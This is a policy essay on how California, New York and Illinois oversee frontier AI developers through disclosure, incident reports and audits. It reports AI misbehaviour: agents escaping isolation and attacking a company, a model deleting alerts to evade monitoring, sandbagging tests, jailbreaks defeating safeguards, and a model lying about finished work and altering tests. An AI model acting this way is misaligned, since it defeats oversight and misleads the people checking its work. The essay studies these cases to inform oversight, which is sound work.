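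### Whether the laws require states to estimate the risk

Some of the criticism fits an earlier California bill, SB 1047, better than the laws that states later passed. Ball and Rozenshtein were writing against that bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to give "reasonable assurance," under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure or a mass-casualty event with certain weapons. A state official checking that assurance would have had to judge how dangerous a model was.

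SB 53 requires less. Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify." Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

An enforcer can sometimes catch an exaggerated safety claim without estimating the risk. For example, a statistician who knows no biology can show that 300 tests without a failure do not support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

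This reply is convincing for missing documents, broken promises and unsupported numbers, but weaker when a state has to verify that precautions work. Ziosi and colleagues say governments should be able to check whether companies' practices are effective, and that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. An office that only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can avoid the hardest science, but it will miss a framework that would not prevent a disaster even if followed faithfully.

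### Federal agencies have more expertise but less power to enforce

Ball and Rozenshtein would let states regulate many uses of AI, such as hiring and customer service, but leave the models themselves to federal bodies. They singled out the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which they said had more technical AI expertise than any other agency, state or federal. History offers some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that drawing on federal expertise, especially in national security, was one of three main reasons Congress has overridden state technology laws. It also found that Congress usually puts a federal rule in place when it does so.

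Bullock argues that the federal government should start building expertise now, because an agency cannot acquire it in days or months. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members released in 2026, would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The bill would also have required CAISI to license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work, and allowed the Department of Commerce to set a minimum standard of quality for frameworks.

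Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written, because for three years it would have overridden state laws on AI development far beyond the three frontier laws. The draft also left unclear what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and ignored the findings.

The federal center is much weaker today than the draft envisaged. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead the administration to alter or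 mute the center's findings.

The federal government also relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. Under the June executive order, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and Just Security, an online law journal, explained that the administration could not have required licensing without authority from an existing or new statute. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on internal controls and independent audits. Duball described the result as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

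Federal officials can still act forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the voluntary program compulsory in practice, without explicit authority from Congress.

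Export controls can stop a dangerous model faster than a state lawsuit could, but they serve a different purpose from the state laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive claims to consumers, but no federal statute requires a developer to publish a frontier AI framework or sets a penalty for departing from one. Outsiders also cannot check how the administration decides which models to restrict. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models.

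OpenAI's proposal would fill only part of this gap. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed the deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty. Developers could therefore easily avoid evaluation if the center were understaffed. The proposal would also create enforceable penalties for breaking transparency and safety duties, and would override state laws on the same risks only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

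Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026) argues that blocking state enforcement can reduce deterrence. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act, would have overridden new state laws on frontier audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would generally have left the deployment and use of AI to the states, much as Ball and Rozenshtein proposed. The bill's sponsor has since revised it.

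## The case for dividing the work among prosecutors, specialist offices and outside auditors

A state can divide the work of overseeing frontier AI developers instead of giving it all to a consumer office or relying on a federal agency it cannot direct. Its attorney general can handle the lawsuits while others judge the technical questions. A specialist agency might collect developers' reports and write detailed rules, and outside auditors might examine what happens inside the companies.

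California, New York and Illinois have each adopted part of this design. Scott Singer and colleagues explain the thinking behind it in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues argue that laws like SB 53 ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use.

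SB 53 deals much more with disclosure than with verification. Bommasani and colleagues, who first outlined the "trust but verify" approach behind it, had warned that transparency alone was insufficient, citing the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, enforcers may act only in fairly egregious cases.

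### How each state divides the work

If a developer in California discovers that a model has deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, the developer has 15 days to report the event to OES. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. OES reviews the report and decides whether to tell other agencies. If the attorney general hears about the event and suspects a violation, the attorney general's office has to gather its own evidence, because the developer's short report would prove little in court.

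In New York the developer would report the same event to DIGIT within 72 hours. DIGIT would already have the developer's registration, and could have issued rules on how much detail a report needs. It must consider passing the report to the attorney general, whose ASSET Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will also provide technical expertise to investigations across the attorney general's office, StateScoop reported, so New York plans to have some expertise in both offices.

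From 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor, and the attorney general will get a redacted copy of each yearly report. If a developer does not hire one, a lawyer can prove the violation without technical expertise. If the auditor describes a broken promise, the attorney general can use ordinary investigative powers to seek the redacted passages and the records behind them, and could call the auditor as a witness.

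California and New York both considered audits and dropped them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and given the attorney general the unredacted reports on request, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In New York, MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes a first version of the bill that would have required developers to hire auditors and send the attorney general annual reports.

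### California's plan to certify auditors

California is now bringing audits back in stages. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Both give the work to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology, personnel and purchasing departments. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

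California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a frontier developer to hire one. A California Senate press release on the signing of SB 813 describes its framework as voluntary. AB 1405 covers only audits that another state statute requires, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that California had no such statute as of June 2026.

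On September 18 Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives it until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for certifying verifiers, and until December 1, 2027 to finish preparing for the register. The order also told the agency to consult OES and national experts about four possible changes to state law:

- placing verifiers on site at every large frontier developer to carry out periodic audits;
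- having frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The agency published its answer in November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the main recommendations, under which the state would replace the companies' own standards with baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. The deadline for incident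 reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

These changes would probably take California from the weakest verification of the three states to the strongest, but they need legislation. On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order so that agencies could prepare for bills the legislature had not yet passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put independent verification into law. One bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

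### What the Volkswagen case required

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a good test of the general idea, because different organizations measured the pollution, confirmed the cheating and sued. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW. The Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on most routes, although both had passed tests in a laboratory at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

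The engineers published their results in May 2014. The board's staff questioned Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults and began a recall that December to update the software. The board then tested repaired cars and again found excess emissions. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015.

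The main lawsuits came after that. The US Justice Department sued in January 2016 and eventually obtained a guilty plea and $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. More than 40 states settled consumer protection claims over "clean diesel" advertisements for about $600 million in total. Their attorneys general could bring an ordinary deception case without measuring any exhaust themselves.

This is good evidence that a consumer office can win a technical case when others supply the science. But the engineers and the regulator had advantages that their counterparts in frontier AI mostly lack. A nonprofit paid the engineers, so Volkswagen could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. They could get a car without the company's permission, whereas nobody outside a developer can test a model that only its employees use. The law set a numerical limit, so everyone agreed on what counted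 as too much pollution. The board had its own laboratory and could keep new cars off the market, and no state agency has a similar power over new models.

| | Volkswagen | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | University engineers, with money from a nonprofit | The developer; certified verifiers if it volunteers | The developer | The developer; from 2028 also an auditor it hires |
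| Who confirms | State and federal pollution regulators | OES reviews incident reports only | DIGIT, if it acquires the expertise | No agency has a clear duty to |
| Who sues | Justice Department and attorneys general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The middle row is the weakest part of all three designs. An auditor's finding is much more useful to an attorney general if a public agency can repeat the test. Volkswagen resisted for 16 months after the engineers published their results, and gave in only after regulators had confirmed them and withheld an approval it needed.

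Outsiders can still test publicly sold models the way the engineers tested the cars. A university team could pay for access to a model, try to get its help with a cyberattack and compare the results with the developer's transparency report. If the two differed widely, an attorney general would have a reason to subpoena the developer's own tests. The team would have to use a wide range of attacks, because a model might behave better when it detects a test, as the cars did.

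### How a financial regulator took on new technology before

In New York, DIGIT would have to confirm what developers report, and Bullock doubts that a financial regulator can do this. But the Department of Financial Services has twice taken on technology that was new to it, and its record gives some idea of what to expect.

The department issued its rules for virtual currency in June 2015. Companies that dealt in bitcoin and similar assets with New Yorkers had to get a license, known as a BitLicense, and meet requirements on capital, security and money laundering. The department had granted only four of these licenses by the end of 2017, and some companies left the state instead of applying. The virtual currency unit grew large only under Adrienne Harris, who led the department from 2021 to 2025. By 2023, Harris counted more than 60 people in the unit.

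By then the unit was bringing substantial cases. Coinbase, a large exchange licensed since 2017, agreed in January 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. The department had found that by late 2021 Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions, a problem regulators could recognize without understanding the mathematics of a blockchain.

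The department's cybersecurity rules took effect in March 2017. They required banks, insurers and other licensed companies to run a security program, certify their compliance every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets. The department created a cybersecurity division in 2019 and brought its first charges under the rules in July 2020, accusing First American, a title insurer, of leaving hundreds of millions of documents exposed on its website. The company's testers had found the flaw in December 2018, but it stayed open until a journalist reported it the following May. First American settled for $1 million in 2023.

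The issues in the First American case are close to those the RAISE Act covers, since the case depended on what the company's tests showed and what managers did about it. But it came three years and four months after the rules took effect. If DIGIT took that long, counting from January 1, 2027, New York's first case would come in spring 2030, by which time developers may have replaced today's models several times.

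The department was also better placed in 2015 and 2017 than DIGIT is now. It had supervised banks and insurers for decades and could send examiners to look at their records. Even virtual currency companies posed familiar problems with reserves and money laundering. Security specialists were fairly easy to find and could work from published standards. A frontier developer must register with DIGIT but does not need its approval to release a model, and the larger penalties depend on the attorney general.

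The department's past success makes it a sensible choice for registering developers, collecting reports and turning a short statute into detailed rules. It is much weaker evidence that the department can judge capability evaluations, which are unlike anything it has supervised.

### Reports that may never reach the attorney general

Dividing the work creates a risk that the people who can sue never see the evidence. OES can keep a report without telling the attorney general, and DIGIT can decide not to forward one. From 2027, OES must produce an anonymized annual summary of critical safety incidents for the governor and legislature, but an attorney general who saw only that summary would not learn which developer was involved.

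If California kept developers' incident reports away from prosecutors, it would risk losing evidence without gaining much candor. An argument for doing so comes from aviation. Airline pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports with the aviation regulator. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and the program works because this gives pilots a reason to be candid. Under the frontier laws, by contrast, reporting is compulsory, and a developer that reports an incident gets no immunity from a suit over it.

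Legislators could fix most of this by requiring OES and DIGIT to send every incident report to the attorney general, as Illinois requires developers to do. Giving the attorney general full audit reports would also help. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive only redacted copies, and developers may remove the passages that matter most.

The same problem exists between states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The paper argued that some of the most serious risks may appear before a model reaches the public, and that developers sometimes run their most advanced models internally with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents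 with some safeguards switched off. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

An incident like this can hurt people in any state, but only three states will receive reports under their own laws. Financial regulators have shown that sharing is practical. Many already exchange licensing records for mortgage lenders and money transmitters through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System. A shared channel would also let California, New York and Illinois compare what one developer told each of them and ask it to explain any discrepancies.

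The proposal is promising, but New York would have to decide who may read the reports. Each additional office that receives them increases the chance of a leak, and states differ in what their public records laws let them keep secret. A state without a frontier AI law could use a report only to prepare for an emergency or to build a case under its older statutes. It would also be odd for DIGIT to send reports to dozens of other states before committing to send them to its own attorney general.

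### Auditors who depend on the companies they examine

Even a complete audit report is of little use if the auditor was afraid to criticize the client. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems for the companies that create them. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reported. The pressure is stronger than in ordinary accounting because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with a thousand clients loses little income if it offends one, but if only a dozen or so companies need a frontier audit, an auditor that loses two of them may lose much of its income.

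Auditors may depend on a developer for access to its models as well as for fees. When METR investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI provided the access free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. A state that had to buy the same access would spend the equivalent of about 40% of the maximum SB 53 penalty on one investigation, before paying any staff.

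California's November recommendations include funding CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The cluster could run openly available models and analyze large sets of test results. Running OpenAI's models on it would require OpenAI to hand over the weights, so auditors would still need the company's cooperation.

The recommendations also suggest a more direct remedy, in which state officials assign auditors to companies. Economists have tested something similar on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants. Each of those plants got a randomly chosen auditor paid from a common fund,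 and technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old rules often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

This experiment is the best available evidence that who pays and assigns auditors affects what they report. It supports California's idea over the Illinois system, in which developers choose their own auditors. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much came from auditors knowing that someone might repeat their measurements. States would need to be able to assign auditors at random and repeat their measurements.

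### Too few auditors, and nobody to check them

The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of AB 1405 made a different objection. According to a California Legislature analysis, they argued that the bill imposed audits before the state had comprehensive standards and qualified auditors. They have a point about the supply of auditors. Frontier audits require rarer skills than audits of the software that employers and landlords use to make decisions about people. Even for that software, Miller (2025) reported in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, only a handful of companies provided independent audits in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* found similar doubts about whether employers could hire credible auditors to test for bias.

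The people who have those skills also move between the groups that an audit is supposed to keep apart. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and OES gained an expert from one of them. But if such moves are common, an auditor may be examining a future employer.

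Supporters can reply that auditors will not appear until someone has to hire them. Illinois gave the market about a year and a half between signing its law and the first compulsory audits. Illinois also needs far fewer auditors than it would for a law on hiring software, because a dozen developers would need at most a dozen teams a year. A few good teams could be enough for Illinois, though they would be stretched if California and New York required audits under different rules. The three states could avoid that by accepting the same audit.

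Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, doubts that verification laws can work at all, since they become outdated almost as soon as they pass. This objection applies more strongly to a statute that prescribes particular tests than to one that lets an agency certify the testers. The Government Operations Agency can revise its criteria without waiting for the legislature, though it has to know enough to revise them well.

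Someone must still judge the auditors. Johnson reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, so at least some people are willing to help write them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes rules in AB 1405 against conflicts of interest and misconduct. An agency's ordinary administrative staff can enforce many of these rules, for example by checking whether an auditor owns shares in a client or recently worked there, but they cannot tell whether an honest auditor ran poor tests.

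Accounting had the same weakness. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress set up a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and the board hired experienced accountants to review samples of those audits. The European Union took a step toward this for AI when it appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web. No US state has anything similar for frontier models.

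A state could instead pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. The technicians in Gujarat could check only a sample of hundreds of plants, but a state with a dozen developers could check every one. If the first team reported that a model gave no useful help with a weapon and the second got such help within a week, even a lawyer with no technical training would know that something was wrong. Often the disagreement would be less clear, with one team calling an answer dangerous and the other calling it textbook knowledge. Two teams with the same background might also miss the same weakness. The state would need at least a few staff who have tested frontier models to settle the unclear disagreements and to suspect when both teams have missed something.

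## Which parts of reviewing a risk disclosure need frontier expertise

People who think consumer offices can oversee frontier developers tend to picture a lawyer holding a company to its published promise, while people who doubt it tend to picture the same lawyer trying to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Reviewing one disclosure can involve both tasks and several others, but the frontier laws don't require all of them.

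| Task | Skill it takes | Does a consumer office have it? | Do the frontier laws call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the disclosure is complete | Careful reading | Yes | Omissions are violations, but California assigns nobody to look for them |
| Compare it with the developer's framework | Legal interpretation and some technical vocabulary | Mostly | Yes, to prove a departure from the framework |
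| Compare it with internal records | Subpoenas, depositions, help with test logs | Mostly | Yes, in most cases about a departure |
| Judge whether the evaluations support the conclusion | Statistics and experience of testing frontier models | Statistics at most | Only if the state says a statement was misleading |
| Judge whether the safeguards suffice | Experience of attacking and defending frontier models | No | No, unless the framework promises a particular result |
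| Triage an incident report | Legal classification, security investigation, knowledge of how models behave | In part | Yes; in California, OES must review developers' reports |
| Design a remedy | Drafting settlements, with technical help to make them specific | In part | SB 53 provides only for a fine; other orders depend on older statutes |

California law requires an agency to do only one of these tasks, reviewing incident reports, which is one of the harder ones. The others get done only if someone chooses to do them.

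OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, is a useful test case. Within five days, a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking SB 53, and much of the evidence is public.

### Checking the document against a list

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's purpose, the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and the work of two outside evaluators, Irregular and Apollo Research. A paralegal with a list of SB 53's required contents could confirm that each subject appears. The list does not specify a length. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's card ran to 33 pages, while Anthropic published 212 pages about a competing model on the same day.

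Careful readers can also find gaps that they can't evaluate. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one cybersecurity test, citing problems with its infrastructure. Anyone can ask about the other six, but only someone who knows the test can judge whether leaving them out changed the result.

No California agency has to do even this much, so ARI expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Bonta said in December that his office was monitoring compliance with the law, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

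### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, prohibit it from releasing such a model without first putting safeguards in place, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI did have safeguards against people misusing the model. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts.

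The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained about a different danger, misalignment, in which the model itself might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that OpenAI's framework required separate safeguards against misalignment and that the company appeared to have released the model without them. A reviewer who only looked for the word "safeguards" would have found pages of safeguards and missed the problem. Noticing it took some technical vocabulary, but no ability to test a model.

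OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous," but said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI had included this explanation in the system card and promised to clarify the framework in future versions.

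Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so Calvin was not neutral, but the LessWrong post reached the same conclusion.

If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, the state would have a fairly simple case, because it would not have to show that the model was dangerous. It would have to prove that OpenAI rated the model high, released it and lacked the safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating, and OpenAI's defense was that it did not need the safeguards. The state could use a subpoena to find out which ones it had.

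OpenAI's reading would make the case much harder, because the state would then have to deal with the model's autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. In the cybersecurity section of the system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." But the card also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test by Irregular of whether it could plan and carry out an attack in several stages. A lawyer can find both passages, but only someone who knows the tests can say which one better predicts how the model would behave over a long task.

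A lawyer could still argue from the text that OpenAI treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was high, but took precautions because it could not rule this out. The LessWrong post argued that OpenAI should have done the same for autonomy. This is a reasonable argument about caution, but its legal force depends on whether the framework requires caution in both cases.

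So the dispute was mostly about wording, which consumer lawyers deal with all the time. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge might do the same with a framework. SB 53's good-faith defense covers statements about risk and compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. An office with ordinary lawyers and one good technical adviser could probably have brought this case. Bonta's office told Nolan it would not confirm or deny an investigation.

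The LessWrong post, whose author thought OpenAI had broken the law, warned that enforcing it this way would punish a company for making a strong commitment and being honest about not meeting it. The company can respond by weakening the commitment, as long as it publishes the change with a justification, so enforcers may get only one case out of each promise. The author also doubted that a fine in the millions would delay a release by even a day.

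### What the internal records would add

According to the LessWrong post, which quotes the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. Any consumer lawyer would want to know when it realized this. If employees noticed the ambiguity only after the model was ready, their emails might suggest that the company changed the meaning of a promise because keeping it was inconvenient. Old planning documents would help the company if they showed that employees had always understood the safeguards to depend on autonomy.

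The public description of the cyber safeguards summarizes a longer internal report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, used that report to conclude that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Investigators could subpoena the report and the committee's minutes, as they would in any consumer case.

Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Developers may hire contractors to attack their models before release, so a contractor could know that a developer had ignored a bad result but be unsure whether it was safe to tell the state.

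Lawyers would start to need help with the test logs. In OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. It passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%, but its success rate per attempt could be much lower. A model that succeeded in only 5% of attempts would still have a 56% chance of passing any one scenario. A data analyst from a discrimination case could explain this after reading the rules of the test, without having worked on a frontier model.

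### Whether the evaluations support the conclusion

The analyst's skills would help much less with the question METR took up in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

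OpenAI also noted that its simulated networks lacked the defenses and monitoring of a hardened target and had less of the clutter that makes a real network harder to attack. It therefore treated passing all three of its cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for a high rating. A lawyer could check that the model had passed all three, but deciding what further evidence would settle the rating takes someone who has tested such models.

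A consistency check can also miss why a risk is low, which determines how long it will stay low. Good safeguards may still work on the next model, but a risk that is low because a model isn't capable enough can rise as soon as the company trains a better one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo Research's sabotage tests, compared with 0.66 for the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that gains like this may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. A lawyer could understand this warning once an expert had written it down, but would be less likely to think of it while reading a report that said the risk was low.

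Tests can also fail to detect a problem. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on knowledge tests in subjects such as biology. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the developer's tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch a misaligned model 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they would catch it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. The developer could publish the same clean result in both cases. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating how often the tests would catch a misaligned model takes people who have built such tests and seen models get past them.

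A developer with weak tests has not necessarily broken the law, since a company can reach a conclusion in good faith on evidence that an outside expert finds weak. The state might have a case if the company described its tests misleadingly, but it would first need an expert to establish how well the tests worked. For a government trying to prevent a catastrophe, knowing why a risk is low may be more useful than the conclusion itself, but the frontier laws give enforcers little reason to find out.

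### Whether the safeguards are good enough

Because the three laws set no maximum level of risk, a state can usually win a case without deciding whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It may have to decide that if the developer's framework promises a result, such as reducing a risk "sufficiently", because someone could in principle check whether the developer kept that promise.

GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard that would be. According to the LessWrong post, people who competed to defeat its safeguards found six complete and 14 partial jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI decided these did not have to block the release. In ten hours, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also found a single prompt that defeated the safeguards for about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, when testers could try each request up to 200 times.

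A consumer lawyer may see this as a safeguard that an attacker can defeat. OpenAI could reply that it monitors accounts, and that someone making 200 prohibited requests would lose access long before succeeding. That depends on how quickly the monitoring works, how easily an attacker could open new accounts, and whether a skilled attacker would need anything like 200 attempts. A consumer office has nobody who can answer these questions, and experts who can may disagree.

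Lawyers can avoid the problem when a company has only promised to follow a procedure, such as a committee review, because its records will show whether the review took place. A committee that followed every step may have complied even if its decision was terrible.

### Sorting incident reports

In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex had to get through a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted the alerts and finished the task.

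A model that disabled its developer's real monitoring system this way might have caused a critical safety incident. This model almost certainly did not, because the scenario asked it to evade defenses, and SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. But the model used a route the test's designers had not intended. An official reading a three-paragraph report would have to work out whose monitoring the model had disabled, what the test was for, and whether the behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could answer the first two questions with some help, but the third requires someone who knows how surprising the behavior is.

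Definitions may not settle such cases quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the phrase "critical safety incident" with similar language in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices it may live with for years. OES must also accept reports from the public, as Future of Privacy Forum notes, so its staff will have to separate real warnings from alarming chatbot conversations.

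Once the facts are known, enforcers need less expertise to see what went wrong. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. In a joint letter with other states that August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cited press accounts and faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was actually isolated. Any security specialist could make this criticism, and any lawyer could explain it to a judge. But the officials did not have to find the incident among many short reports, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already described it publicly.

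### Telling a developer what to fix

If the state wins, someone has to decide what the developer must do. Consumer offices regularly write settlements and could easily adapt some of their terms. For example, OpenAI could agree to install the disputed safeguards, or to have a senior executive certify before each release that the company had followed its framework.

A court might strike down a term that tells a company to behave "reasonably." After patient data leaked from LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable data-security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it didn't tell LabMD what it had to do or stop doing. An order to keep frontier models "securely contained" could have the same weakness. The state would have to specify which connections the company must cut, who must check them and how often, without locking in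 a method that next year's models could defeat.

An attorney general can hire an expert to draft these terms and ask for an independent monitor to check them. This is a smaller job than judging every disclosure, because it comes up only after a successful case. The office would still need to know enough to choose the expert well.

### Whether AI tools can fill the gap

An office without enough experts could use AI tools, which should be good at the tasks the office can already do. A language model can compare two versions of a framework in seconds or search a million subpoenaed emails for discussions of a disputed phrase. It will make mistakes, but a lawyer can catch many of them by reading the original passage. An office investigating OpenAI would have reason not to send those emails to an OpenAI product, but it could run an openly available model on its own computers.

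When a question requires expert judgment, staff who lack it can't check the tool's answer. The tool may also be careless or dishonest about its own work. One programmer quoted in the LessWrong post complained in early 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex, "like all other models," would lie about finishing work and change tests to make them pass. An AI reviewer that did the same could report checking every result in a risk assessment when it had checked only a few.

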